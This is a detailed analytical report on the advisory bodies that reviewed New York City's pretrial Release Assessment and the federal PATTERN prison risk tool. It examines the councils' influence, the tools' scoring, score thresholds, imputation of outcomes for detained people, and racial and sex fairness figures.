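Sources give the council different names. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's biography *Ojmarrah Mitchell* calls it "New York City's Pretrial Research Advisory Council," while Brown calls it the "Failure to Appear Tool (FTA) Research Advisory Council." Both biographies also list service on an advisory council in Philadelphia, again under different names.

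### What the council changed

Five pieces of advice or decisions in the technical report involve the council. The evidence that the council affected the outcome is strong for only one of them.

| Decision | Who receives credit | Evidence of the council's influence |
|---|---|---|
| How to code race and ethnicity | The council | Strong: the advice is specific, and CJA kept using the rule |
| Additional analyses | The council | Weak: nobody published the requests or the results |
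| Five conditions for transparency | The council and others consulted | Limited: the partnership was already committed to transparency |
| Three-part recommendation | Judges, court staff, the council and others | Weak: the old tool also had three parts |
| Redesigned court form | ideas42, the council, judges and court staff | Weak: nobody identified the council's suggestions |

#### Race coding

CJA's interviewers ask about race and ethnicity in separate, voluntary questions, so a person can report being both Black and Hispanic. To compare error rates across groups, the teams had to put each person into one group, and they considered several ways to do it. The council advised them to code people as they would probably appear to someone in the courtroom. The teams followed this advice and put Black Hispanic people in the Black group.

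| Group | Arrest records under the council's rule | If Black Hispanic people had counted as Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 561,105 (56.1%) | 495,260 (49.5%) |
| Hispanic | 268,920 (26.9%) | 334,765 (33.5%) |
| White | 115,607 (11.6%) | 115,607 (11.6%) |
| Other | 54,429 (5.4%) | 54,429 (5.4%) |

The rule moved 65,845 records. The argument for it is sensible. If police officers and judges treat people differently because of how they look, a fairness test should group people who are exposed to the same treatment. But nobody had recorded how the people in these records looked, so the teams inferred it from self-reported answers, assuming that a person who identifies as Black and Hispanic looks Black to a judge.

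The rule also kept results for Black Hispanic people from being reported separately, though the teams had enough data to do so. Black Hispanic people accounted for more than half as many records as white people. The fairness tables also have no row for the "Other" group, which includes 32,750 records of Asian people. The teams attributed that grouping to small numbers, not to the council.

The council's advice changed the comparisons used to judge whether the Release Assessment is fair, though probably only slightly. It did not change anyone's score, because race is not an input to the tool. The teams projected that the new tool would recommend ROR for 86.6% of Black people, 89.6% of Hispanic people and 90.9% of white people. If Black Hispanic people received ROR recommendations at the same rate as other Hispanic people, taking them out of the Black group would lower its rate to about 86.2%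 and widen the gap with white people from 4.3 percentage points to 4.7. The teams did not publish results under any other coding, so the true effect could be larger or go the other way.

The rule stayed in use after the project ended. Fox and Peterson again put Black and Black Hispanic people in one group when they reported the first results from court in September 2020. This is the council's clearest lasting influence.

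#### Additional analyses

Asking for more analysis is one of the most useful things a reviewer can do, because it can expose a problem that the builders did not look for. The teams say the council made such requests, both when they describe its role and when they describe sharing the candidate factors. They do not list the requests or say that they carried them out.

The fairness tests are weak evidence of the council's influence. The teams cited Kleinberg's proof to explain why they could not satisfy every definition of fairness, and another of his papers on why simple scoring rules are hard to calibrate exactly. But both papers were public, and competent analysts would have known them without having him as an adviser. The teams also found that the tool overstated court attendance for women with low scores, and launched it anyway. A list of the council's requests might have shown whether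 its members had asked for that test and what they thought of the result.

#### Transparency conditions

The partnership had decided early on that the tool must be transparent. After consulting the council and others, it turned that aim into five conditions:

1. The factors, their weights and the scoring method must be known.
2. Judges, lawyers, advocates and affected people must be able to understand how the tool works.
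3. Each person's form must show the answers and the records behind them.
4. People must be able to inspect and challenge an individual result.
5. The court must be able to correct a factor or score during the arraignment.

The last two conditions can change the recommendation a judge reads. Suppose a person charged with a violent felony has another case pending, has lived at their last two addresses for less than three years, and appears to have no phone. The score starts at 25 and loses 3, 2 and 3 points for these facts, which leaves 17 and a recommendation to "consider all options." If the defense lawyer shows that the client has a phone, the score rises to 20 and the form recommends ROR.

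The teams also cited their commitment to accuracy and transparency in choosing logistic regression, a standard method whose results they could round into whole points, over more opaque techniques such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. That decision may have mattered more than anything else on this list, because it determined whether a lawyer could check a score by hand. Several council members specialized in machine learning, but the teams did not mention whether any of them argued for a more complex model.

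The council's contribution to the five conditions is hard to isolate because the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also called for several of the same protections. The council may have written the conditions, improved a draft or simply agreed with it.

#### The three-part recommendation

The partnership considered replacing the old tool's three categories with two. It also considered showing a score with no recommendation, but the people it consulted mostly found an explicit recommendation helpful. After asking judges, court staff, the council and others, it kept three categories and replaced "moderate risk" with "consider all options," which only people charged with felonies can receive. In this case, the council at most contributed to the decisions to keep three categories and rename the middle one.

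The choice of threshold mattered much more. The partnership chose to recommend ROR for as many people as it could without raising the projected number of missed court dates, and it applied that rule separately to misdemeanors, nonviolent felonies and violent felonies. A single threshold for everyone would have raised projected missed dates by 41% among people charged with violent felonies while lowering them among people charged with misdemeanors. The share of people recommended for ROR was projected to rise from 34.8% to 88.4%, mainly because of where the new thresholds were set.

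The teams wrote that advice from the council, judges, advocates and affected people played "a substantial role" in revising the recommendations. They did not say who made the final decision on the thresholds or what the council thought of it. That decision had the greatest potential effect on defendants, but without this information nobody can separate the council's part in it from everyone else's.

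#### The court form

The new form gives the chance of returning to court, whereas the old one gave the chance of failing to appear. It writes this chance as a frequency, such as "87 out of 100," because people tend to understand frequencies better than percentages. It also shows the whole range of scores so that judges can see where a person falls. The recommendation is at the bottom because many judges flip through their papers from the bottom right corner.

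The two research teams wrote that ideas42 led this work "in partnership with" the council, judges and court staff, and that the council's feedback was one of the direct causes of refinements. A year later, ideas42 instead traced the design to a literature review, early tests with judges, and interviews with 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defense lawyers. It named CJA, the Mayor's Office and the two research teams as its partners, but not the council. Both accounts can be true if the council commented on drafts that ideas42 had based on its own research. In that case, the council's role was probably minor.

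Fox and Peterson were much more specific about the effects of the community meetings. As a result of those meetings, CJA removed the word "defendant" from the form, changed how its interviewers introduce themselves, and began offering workshops on what happens at and after arraignment. These changes are modest, but each can be traced to the meetings, and nobody published a similar list for the council.

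### What members wrote later

We found no public statement by a member about the council's work. Two members wrote about pretrial tools in general, and neither became an advocate for them.

Chouldechova and Lum (2020) published *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments* in the same month as the technical report. They argued that AI was unlikely to predict much better than existing tools, because missed court dates and new arrests are inherently hard to predict. Any large gain would require powerful new risk factors, which they doubted exist. This fits New York's decision to keep the model simple, though it is not evidence that Lum recommended it.

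Chouldechova and Lum also raised concerns in their paper that apply to New York's tool, though they did not connect them to it. A model trained on cases from before a successful program to improve court attendance will probably overestimate risk afterward. New York's training data ended in 2013, before the bail reform and expanded support services of 2020. They also reported the objection that interviewing people without a lawyer present endangers their right not to incriminate themselves. CJA's staff interview people before arraignment, and two of the tool's eight factors come from the answers.

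The MacArthur Foundation commissioned that paper, and a thirteen-person project group commented on drafts. The group included Southerland; Chouldechova, who had served on the Arnold board; Sandra Mayson, who later served on RTI's advisory board; and the critics Robinson and Koepke. The same few experts advised the owners of these tools and wrote many of the main critiques of them. Owners therefore had access to serious criticism, but few qualified people were left who had no connection to the field's institutions.

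Southerland was the harsher critic. In an essay for the ACLU, he made "frameworks for accountability" a condition of using such tools for the public good. In *The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System*, Southerland (2021) went further and argued that the turn to these tools was "destined to fall short" of its aims. He objected mainly that the tools try to predict and correct the behavior of accused people and leave the system itself alone. He wanted officials and designers to have to prove that a tool does not perpetuate racial harm, and he wanted similar tools used to detect bias in the decisions of police, prosecutors and judges. He did not expect immediate abolition, and called his position "a pragmatic abolitionist ethos" that would move money from incarceration to community well-being.

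Other members went on to work on AI more broadly. Venkatasubramanian joined the White House science office in 2021 and helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to a biography published by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Lum became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, leading a team that measures AI model behavior that affects society, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's page *Kristian Lum*.

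### Did the council lend legitimacy?

An advisory council can help a tool's owner even if the owner ignores its advice, because respected names make the tool look better tested. No published critic seems to have made this charge against the New York council, but legal scholars have made related arguments about reforming such tools. *Racializing Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that both adjusting the tools and abolishing them through law can lend legitimacy to the way race structures society. Ngozi Okidegbe doubts that public participation in designing and adopting pretrial algorithms can cure their racial effects, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends recent legal scholarship. If public participation can't do that, seven experts with no formal power are unlikely to do better.

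Some of the project's language supports the concern. CJA's website advertises the "independent" council without mentioning that its members had not endorsed the tool. The teams wrote that working with the council had the "intended benefit of increasing transparency," yet the public cannot read what the council advised. ideas42 wanted the form to make the recommendation "seem as reliable as possible," and suggested telling judges that multiple outside research teams had validated it. Although that suggestion didn't involve the council, it shows that the designers saw outside checking as a way to persuade judges.

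One reasonable reply is that the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) did not try very hard to trade on the members' names. The partnership printed the no-endorsement statement, and CJA's *Key Partners in the Release Assessment Update Process* does not mention the council. Serving on the council did not stop Lum or Southerland from publishing criticism. CJA had also produced release scores for decades and was going to replace the 2003 version anyway, so if the seven members had refused to serve, the same project would probably have gone ahead with fewer critics involved. There is no evidence that any judge or legislator trusted the tool because of the council.

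The reply is persuasive about the members' decision to serve, but it is a weaker defense of CJA and its partners, who could have published the council's requests and their own answers without giving up any control over the tool.

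## The New York model the council reviewed, and what its fairness figures show

The rebuilt Release Assessment starts everyone at 25 points and subtracts some for each of eight facts associated with missed court dates. The teams that built it, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, projected that it would recommend release for far more people and nearly eliminate the racial gap in errors. Most of the projected improvement came from the score cutoff the partnership chose for recommending release, and very little came from better prediction.

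### From a million arrests to eight factors

The teams worked with 1,000,169 arrests that led to a felony or misdemeanor case lasting beyond arraignment. They built the model on half of the records from 2009 to 2013 (363,732 records) and used the other half to estimate outcomes for people in jail. They tested the model on arrests from 2014. They left out 2015 because they could follow those cases for only six months after the end of the year, compared with 18 months for earlier cases.

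The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) reports that the tool is based on 1.6 million cases, but its points come from less than a quarter of that number. The 1.6 million figure excludes duplicate and incomplete records but includes cases that ended at arraignment, which the teams later dropped.

The roughly 2,000 candidate factors covered earlier convictions, earlier bench warrants, pending cases and community ties. They differed in the type of charge, the number of events, the period covered and the time since the latest event. Both teams found that people with more events, or more recent ones, missed more court dates. The old tool's only question about warrants was whether a person had any earlier one. In the 2014 data, 30.5% of released people with a warrant in the past year missed a date, compared with 18.3% of those whose last warrant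 was two to five years old. Two of the old questions, one about work or school and one about expecting someone at arraignment, were not among the final eight factors.

| Factor | Answer | Coefficient | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last bench warrant | Under 1 year | 0.738 | 6 |
| | 1 to 2 years | 0.544 | 4 |
| | 2 to 5 years | 0.395 | 3 |
| Two or more bench warrants in five years | Yes | 0.179 | 2 |
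| Any conviction in the past year | Yes | 0.213 | 2 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in three years | One | 0.097 | 1 |
| | Two | 0.194 | 2 |
| | Three or more | 0.291 | 3 |
| Felony conviction in ten years | Yes | 0.128 | 1 |
| Pending case | Yes | 0.308 | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses | 3 years or more | −0.146 | 0 |
| | Under 3 years | 0.181 | 2 |
| | No address | 0.477 | 5 |
| Reachable by phone | No | 0.455 | 3 |

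The coefficients come from a logistic regression, which adds up those that apply to a person and converts the sum into a probability. Each coefficient changes the odds, which are the ratio of missed court dates to appearances. A warrant in the past year has a coefficient of 0.738, which roughly doubles the odds of a missed date compared with no warrant in the past five years.

To turn the coefficients into points, the teams scaled them, rounded them to whole numbers and shifted the address points so that no answer would add to the score. They adapted this procedure from *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), which tried it on 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city prosecutor's office. In those cases, a rule using only age and earlier missed court dates performed almost identically to a random forest using 64 facts. This suggests that New York gave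 up little accuracy by choosing a simple score, though the teams did not publish the same comparison for their own model.

The teams did more than scale and round the coefficients. The coefficient for having no phone is almost 1.5 times the one for having a pending case, yet both lower the score by 3 points, and no single multiplier would round both coefficients to 3. The teams did not explain the adjustment.

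### A worked case

For example, a defendant might have a single recent bench warrant from 18 months ago (4 points), one misdemeanor conviction from two years ago (1), a pending case (3) and less than three years at the last two addresses (2), but be reachable by phone (0). These 10 points are subtracted from 25, for a score of 15. The recommendation is then ROR on a misdemeanor charge and "consider all options" on a nonviolent felony charge.

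The old tool would have been harsher on this person. Even with a job, a phone, a city address and a relative in the courtroom, they could have scored at most 0, which meant "not recommended" whatever the charge.

Time alone can change the new recommendation. If the same arrest came seven months later, the warrant would be more than two years old and would subtract 3 points instead of 4. The score would be 16, enough for an ROR recommendation on the nonviolent felony.

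The points track actual behavior fairly well. Under the model's coefficients, this person's odds of missing a court date are about 3.6 times those of someone with the full 25 points. Released people with 25 points missed a date in 6.6% of cases in 2014, so the model implies a rate of about 20% for this person. The observed rate among released people with 15 points was 20.6%.

### Estimating outcomes for people in jail

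Of the released people with 15 points, 79.4% made every court date. The form that went to judges in 2019 gave the figure as 71 out of 100. Part of the difference comes from people who were never released.

In 2014, 16.2% of people stayed in jail until their cases ended. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the missing outcomes of detained people a problem of "selective labels." The New York teams reasoned that judges tend to jail the people most likely to miss court, so rates based only on released people would look too good.

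They estimated the missing outcomes with a second statistical model, a method called imputation. They built this model on the records reserved for it, using everything the data contained about each person rather than only the eight factors. The rate for each score is an average over everyone, with real outcomes for released people and estimated ones for the rest.

At 15 points, imputation lowers the appearance rate from 79.4% to 74.5%. The estimated rate at 16 points is almost the same, at 74.6%. But the form groups scores together, and the average rate was 71% for scores of 12 to 15 and 76% for the group that includes 16. The threshold for nonviolent felonies falls between 15 and 16, so a judge would have seen a difference of five percentage points across that line, though the estimates for the two scores differ by only 0.1. CJA cut the 71% figure to 62% in March 2026, when it announced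 new rates in *Updating the Data* (2026).

Imputation matters much more for low scores than for high ones. By a rough count from the published tables, nearly 60% of people with scores from 4 to 6 stayed in jail. Of those whom judges released, 59% made every date, while the form gave 50 out of 100. If everyone kept in jail would have missed a date, the rate for the whole group would be about 25%; if they all would have appeared, it would be about 83%. For people with 25 points, the same two extremes give about 88% and 94%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how much the low-score figures depend on the second model. The form didn't make this clear, because it described its rates as applying to "those released with this score."

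The method works only if people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same records. Jung and colleagues call this assumption ignorability. The assumption fails if judges respond to something missing from the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of demeanor, since people who seem responsible may be both more likely to get ROR and more likely to return to court. If that happened in New York, the imputed appearance rates are too high. Jung and colleagues found their own results robust when they tested for the effect of such unmeasured factors, but the New York teams published no similar test.

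A later paper, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026), compared five ways of accounting for detained people in 90,732 Pennsylvania cases, from assuming that all of them would have appeared in court to assuming that none would. Every method relied on assumptions that nobody could verify, and switching methods sometimes changed the predictions more than switching to a different kind of model.

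### Setting the thresholds

The partnership set the thresholds by a rule it called FTA matching, which was meant to keep projected FTAs from rising. In the half of the 2014 records used for testing, 7,510 cases had an FTA: 5,648 misdemeanors, 1,274 nonviolent felonies and 588 violent felonies. Each count became the limit on projected FTAs for that type of charge.

The teams then projected the number of FTAs among people recommended for ROR at each possible threshold. For misdemeanors, they projected 1,437 FTAs at a threshold of 24 and 7,001 at a threshold of 5. They accepted a threshold of 12 as a close match, with 5,836 projected FTAs, which was 188, or 3%, over the budget. The same procedure gave thresholds of 16 for nonviolent felonies and 19 for violent felonies. The teams ruled out exceeding the budget only for violent felonies.

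These budgets depend on how many people judges had released in the past. In 2014, 27.7% of people charged with violent felonies stayed in jail until their cases ended, compared with 10.7% of those charged with misdemeanors. The higher detention rate made the violent-felony budget smaller and the threshold stricter.

Among people who were released, those charged with violent felonies missed court less often than those charged with misdemeanors (9.7% against 13.7%). The old tool had recommended release on recognizance (ROR) slightly more often for the violent felony group (38.5% against 36.3%), but the new thresholds recommended it less often for that group (76.4% against 93.6%). Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) write in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that the system "bakes in" an assumption that judges will want more certainty before releasing someone on a violent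 charge. That may be a reasonable view of the stakes, but the attendance data do not support treating people charged with violent felonies as less likely to return.

### Whether judges would follow the advice

FTA matching also assumes that judges release everyone the tool recommends for ROR and that nobody else misses court. The budget included every FTA in 2014, whatever the judge had decided at arraignment, while the projection included only FTAs among people the tool would recommend for ROR. Jung and colleagues avoided the second assumption by estimating failures across all cases, including people who post bail and then don't appear.

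The partnership had reason to doubt that judges would cooperate. When ideas42 interviewed judges about the old form, it learned that they might ignore the form or its recommendation. When asked how likely a person should be to return to court before being released on recognizance, one judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way."

In the first results from court, judges' practice was far from the assumption. Fox and Peterson reported their decisions in 25,300 cases from November 2019 to March 2020.

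| Most serious charge | Recommended for ROR: judge granted it | Not recommended: judge granted ROR anyway | Not recommended: judge granted ROR or supervised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 88.7% | 43.8% | 80.1% |
| Nonviolent felony | 66.7% | 21.8% | 69.2% |
| Violent felony | 43.9% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

By a rough calculation, this could put misdemeanor FTAs about 16% over the budget. About 3,000 misdemeanor cases in the test records had scores of 11 or below. If judges released the defendants in 80% of these cases, and those defendants missed court about 42% of the time, the average estimated rate for such scores, they would add around 1,000 FTAs to the projected 5,836. If judges also set bail for or jailed 5% of the people recommended for ROR, that would remove about 300.

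The real excess could be smaller, because supervised release may improve attendance. The new advice may not have caused it either, since judges had long released people whom CJA did not recommend. But the calculation undercuts Fox and Peterson's statement that the rise in recommendations came "without an increase in FTAs," a projection that depended on decisions judges weren't making.

For violent felonies, the error was probably in the opposite direction. Judges granted ROR to fewer than half of the people recommended for it and set bail for another 35%, which would tend to produce fewer missed court dates and more time in jail than projected.

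### How much came from the new model

The new points ranked people only slightly better than the old points did. The AUC rose from 0.670 to 0.677, a statistically significant increase that puts about seven more pairs out of every 1,000 in the right order.

In 2014, judges granted ROR at arraignment to 65.4% of people, far more than the 34.8% favored by the old recommendations but fewer than the 88.4% favored by the new ones. The jump in ROR recommendations therefore did not mean that judges would release two and a half times as many people.

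The false positive rate fell from 36.9% to 3.1%. The teams counted only people marked "not recommended" as false positives, leaving out the middle category in both tools. The appendices of their report list outcomes for every score, so readers can separate the effect of the threshold from that of the model. The middle column below keeps the six old questions and their points but applies "not recommended" only to scores of −8 or lower, whereas CJA had applied it to scores of +2 or lower.

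| Released people in the 2014 test records | Old points, old cutoff | Old points, looser cutoff | New points, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "not recommended" | 22,715 | 3,160 | 2,401 |
| Of these, missed a date | 4,587 (20.2%) | 952 (30.1%) | 834 (34.7%) |
| Of these, made every date | 18,128 | 2,208 | 1,567 |
| False positive rate | 36.0% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The first column gives 36.0% instead of the published 36.9%, probably because CJA also marked some people "not recommended" for policy reasons such as an active warrant. Moving the old tool's cutoff would have lowered the rate to 4.4% without a new model. Even the last 1.3 points of the reduction overstate the model's contribution, because the old tool with the looser cutoff still marks more people than the new one. The new scoring did make a real but modest improvement by picking out a somewhat riskier group.

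The same change explains why the FTA rate among people recommended for ROR rose from 6.4% to 11.7%. When a tool recommends nearly everyone instead of only the safest third, the rate in the recommended group will be close to the average for all released people, which was 13.0%. The partnership accepted more missed court dates per 100 recommendations so that fewer reliable people would be denied a recommendation.

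All of these comparisons use the test half of the 2014 records, which the teams had also used to evaluate candidate models and set the thresholds. They had reserved the other half for final measurements but pooled it with the test half to calculate the rates on the form. With eight factors and about 70,000 records, reusing the test half probably inflated the AUC very little, but the gain in AUC was also very small.

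### Racial gaps in the projections

The partnership judged fairness partly by comparing false positive rates and ROR recommendations across groups. The figures below count Black Hispanic people as Black, as the council had advised.

| Measure | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black people | 42.0% | 3.6% |
| False positive rate, white people | 26.6% | 2.7% |
| Gap | 15.4 points | 0.9 points |
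| Ratio | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| No ROR recommendation, Black people | 68.3% | 13.4% |
| No ROR recommendation, white people | 58.9% | 9.1% |
| Gap | 9.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratio | 1.16 | 1.47 |

The gap between Black and white false positive rates almost disappeared, but the ratio between them fell much less. A reliable Black person was still about a third more likely than a reliable white person to be marked "not recommended." On the broader measure, which counts anyone who went without an ROR recommendation for any reason, the gap halved but the ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.47.

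A looser threshold tends to shrink the gap in error rates between groups, because each group's rate approaches zero as the tool approaches recommending everyone. The ratio between the rates need not change. Between men and women, the gap in false positive rates fell from 13.3 percentage points to 1.1, while the ratio stayed at about 1.5.

The gap is a better measure than the ratio of how many people the change could help. Out of 1,000 Black people who would make every court date, the old tool marked 420 "not recommended" and the new one 36. For white people, the number fell from 266 to 27. Both groups benefit greatly, Black people more so. The remaining errors fall unevenly, which the ratio shows better than the gap. The teams reported the gaps but not the ratios, and wrote that the new tool did better on "every metric."

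The published false positive rates also leave out everyone who stayed in jail. These people tend to have lower scores, and a wrong recommendation could harm them the most. The teams had imputed outcomes for them when calculating the rates on the form. Applying those rates to everyone gives a false positive rate of about 4.8%, compared with the published 3.1%. The effect on the racial gap is unknown, but Black people were more likely than white people to stay in jail until their cases ended (18.1% versus 12.7%).

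### The rates shown for women

The teams also tested calibration by checking whether each group's appearance rate was closer to the average for its own score range than to the average for a different one. Across racial groups, the tool failed this test only for white people with scores of 21 or 22, who returned slightly more often than the form indicated and already received an ROR recommendation. A well-calibrated tool can still have unequal false positive rates, as the theorem on conflicting fairness tests would suggest.

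The results by sex were worse. The displayed rates were accurate to within two points for the 81% of women who scored 19 or above, but they overstated how often women with lower scores would return.

| Score | Everyone | Men | Women | Overstatement for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 4.7 points |
| 12–15 | 71.0% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 5.9 points |
| 9–11 | 63.0% | 64.8% | 54.1% | 8.9 points |
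| 7–8 | 56.8% | 58.5% | 46.8% | 10.0 points |
| 4–6 | 49.8% | 51.7% | 42.0% | 7.8 points |
| 0–3 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% | 4.5 points |

Men made up more than three-quarters of the people in every range, so the averages mostly reflect how men behaved. The women's rates for low scores also depend heavily on imputation.

The teams tested a correction by moving women in the affected ranges down to the range that matched their estimated attendance. Women with scores of 16 to 18 would get the recommendation for 12 to 15, which on a nonviolent felony means "consider all options" instead of ROR. Women with scores of 12 to 15 would get "not recommended" on any charge. If the person in the worked case were a woman charged with a misdemeanor, the correction would change her recommendation from ROR to "not recommended."

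The teams noted that the correction would change the recommendation for fewer than 2% of people, and that where the two versions differed, the tool they had built was always the more lenient. But all of the affected people are women, who made up only 17% of the records, so up to 11% of women could be affected. Leaving the tool uncorrected spared those women a harsher recommendation, but it gave judges figures that the teams expected to be wrong. CJA could have printed separate appearance rates for women and left the recommendations unchanged, but the teams did not discuss that option.

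## The federal Independent Review Committee for the prison risk tool, 2019 to 2021

The Arnold Foundation and New York City's tool builders took outside advice voluntarily, but Congress required it for a federal prison tool. The First Step Act, which President Donald Trump signed on December 21, 2018, ordered the attorney general to develop the tool and created an Independent Review Committee to help. The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), scores people serving federal sentences, rather than pretrial defendants, on the chance that they will reoffend after release. The committee had a legal standing that the two councils lacked, but other researchers later found serious errors in the tool it had helped revise.

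### What PATTERN scores

PATTERN predicts two outcomes within three years of release. "General" reoffending means a return to federal prison or any new arrest, excluding most traffic offenses. "Violent" reoffending means an arrest for a suspected act of violence. Men and women have separate scales for each outcome. Each person's risk is rated minimum, low, medium or high for each outcome, and the Bureau of Prisons assigns them the higher of the two levels.

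A prisoner's risk level affects how soon they can leave prison. For every 30 days of successful participation in approved programs, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit under the act toward early transfer to supervision or a setting such as a halfway house. People at minimum or low risk can earn 5 more days.

The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), an update on the tool, gives the example of a 25-year-old man starting a five-year sentence for drug trafficking. He scores 57, which is high risk, with 35 points for age, 16 for criminal history and 6 for past violence. If he completes every program and breaks no rules, his score falls to 21 by the time he leaves, which is low risk. Getting older accounts for 14 of the 36 points he loses.

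### The committee's place in the law

Section 107 of the act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, required the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, to choose a nonpartisan nonprofit as host. The host, rather than the attorney general, had to appoint the committee's members, who would include at least six experts. The committee was due within 30 days of the act's passage, but NIJ did not announce the host, the Hudson Institute, until April 8, 2019, which left just over three months before the tool's deadline.

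Civil rights groups objected to the choice of Hudson as host. In the Leadership Conference's *Statement for the Record*, they urged the Department of Justice to find "a new and appropriate" nonpartisan host before anyone developed the tool. The Department kept Hudson, which named six members to the committee. The Department's 2019 report introducing PATTERN, *The First Step Act of 2018*, gives their biographies.

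| Member | Position in 2019 | Relevant background |
|---|---|---|
| Patti Butterfield | Adjunct faculty member, Southern New Hampshire University | Former senior official and psychologist at the Bureau of Prisons |
| James Byrne | Professor of criminology, University of Massachusetts Lowell | Research on corrections policy |
| Faye Taxman | Professor of criminology, George Mason University | Built a tool for matching services to risks and needs |
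| George Terwilliger | Partner, McGuireWoods | Former acting attorney general |
| John Walters | Chief operating officer, Hudson Institute | Former White House drug policy director |
| John Wetzel | Pennsylvania secretary of corrections | Almost 30 years in corrections |

The committee knew prisons far better than New York's council knew courtrooms, but it had no computer scientist or statistician. The act required every member to have expertise in risk and needs assessment, yet no work on such tools appears in the biographies of Terwilliger and Walters. Walters was also a senior executive of the organization that appointed the members.

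The committee's duties included helping the attorney general review existing tools, recommend prison programs, and review and validate the new system. The attorney general had to develop that system "in consultation with" the committee. The committee's authority was still advisory, because neither provision required the attorney general to follow its advice, answer it in writing or wait for its approval.

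The committee also had to report to Congress within two years of the act's passage. Most of the required topics concerned prisoners whose offenses barred them from earning credits, and the report did not have to assess PATTERN's accuracy. The committee was to dissolve two years after the tool's release.

### What the members could see

The committee had stronger formal rights of access than either of the other councils. The act required the director of the Bureau of Prisons to "promptly respond" to the committee's requests for access to facilities, staff and information.

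The members seem to have worked mainly from other people's results. NIJ had hired outside researchers, chiefly Grant Duwe and Zachary Hamilton, to build the tool. The Department of Justice wrote that these developers analyzed anonymized data, while the committee received "results from the analysis and reanalysis." Anyone who wanted information about PATTERN first had to pass a background investigation.

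The committee could, however, get further tests done. In October 2019, John P. Walters told a House subcommittee that the developers had spent nearly 200 hours on tests and variations of the model at the committee's request (*Testimony Submitted by John P. Walters*, 2019). This work was meant to correct errors, check reliability and remove bias. Members also held weekly calls, discussed material that the Department sent them, and submitted written analyses. New York's builders had reported similar requests from their council but did not say how much work followed.

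### From the first release to the 2020 revision

The developers used records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2015. They built the model on the people who left earlier and tested it on the rest. Attorney General William Barr met committee members on July 11, 2019, eight days before releasing the tool. Walters said the committee discussed "major concerns" about PATTERN with officials before the release, but he did not tell Congress what those concerns were.

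The Department took public comments for 45 days and received nearly 175. On October 7, its officials met the committee to discuss improvements. The Bureau of Prisons then gave the developers more data on programs and rule violations, and they spent over 100 hours on the committee's questions. Barr met the committee again on November 19, and it recommended that he adopt the changes. The revised tool, version 1.2, followed in January 2020 and used 15 factors instead of 17.

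Unlike New York's partnership, the Department of Justice published an account of the changes and what had prompted most of them.

| Change or commitment in January 2020 | Who receives credit |
|---|---|
| Add the time since a person last broke prison rules | The committee and others |
| Count more programs, including psychology treatment, and combine job training with prison industry work | The committee and others |
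| Drop age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the person surrendered voluntarily | Public comment, with the committee's agreement |
| Count all rule violations from the current prison term, however old | No source named |
| Define "general" and "violent" reoffending more clearly | Public comment |
| Publish examples of how scores can fall during a sentence | Public comment |
| Pay new experts to revalidate the tool over five years | Public requests for the data |
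| Publish reoffending rates every quarter | The committee and others, who had asked for real-time figures |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the committee mattered. The Department wrote that it acted on the committee's recommendation after the developers had tested the new measures. The law required consultation, so the Department had a reason to present it as productive, but this record is much more specific than New York's. Dropping the two factors in the third row made the tool about 1% less accurate. Both the Department and the committee accepted that loss to avoid actual or perceived bias.

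### What the Department declined to change

Several groups wanted PATTERN to count only new convictions as reoffending, because many arrests never lead to a conviction. These critics included both the Leadership Conference and the American Conservative Union's research center, according to *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* (Stimson, 2020), a largely favorable Heritage Foundation report.

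The Department refused to switch to convictions, mainly because it estimated that half of the reconviction data was missing and it could not make states supply the rest. It also argued that a three-year window would miss people whose trials ended later, and that other federal agencies measured reoffending by arrests. (The Department of Justice's abstract of the update wrongly lists the switch among the changes made.) The ACLU later called the Department's reasons "inadequate justifications" in a statement printed in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022).

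Critics also feared that counting violations of supervised release as reoffending would penalize Black and Hispanic people. The Department replied that such a violation was the only reoffending for 7.9% of white people, 7.3% of Black people and 7.5% of Hispanic people. That is a fair answer for those three groups, but the Department did not discuss the 13.8% in the same table for "Other," meaning Asian and Native American people.

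The Department turned down three more requests:

- It would not publish the underlying data, because its agreements with states and localities prohibited sharing their criminal records.
- It would not combine the scales for men and women. Men outnumbered women by almost six to one in the data, and it argued that a single scale would overstate women's risk.
- It would not publish reoffending figures in real time, because it could retrieve arrest records for groups only once a month and feared that short-term swings would mislead people.

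The Department linked only the last of these refusals to advice from the committee. It acknowledged rejecting other recommendations but did not list them, so it is unclear whether the committee supported counting only convictions.

### The errors disclosed in January 2021

The act requires the attorney general to revalidate the tool every year. For the first review, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque in August 2020, two researchers who had not built PATTERN. They received the data, the developers' code and the supporting documents, and by that fall they had found many mistakes. NIJ disclosed the mistakes in its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

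The published scoring rules contained four mistakes. The violent scale for women gave up to 20 points for criminal history, when the correct maximum was 10. Two other sets of points were wrong, and so was the cutoff between minimum and low risk for men.

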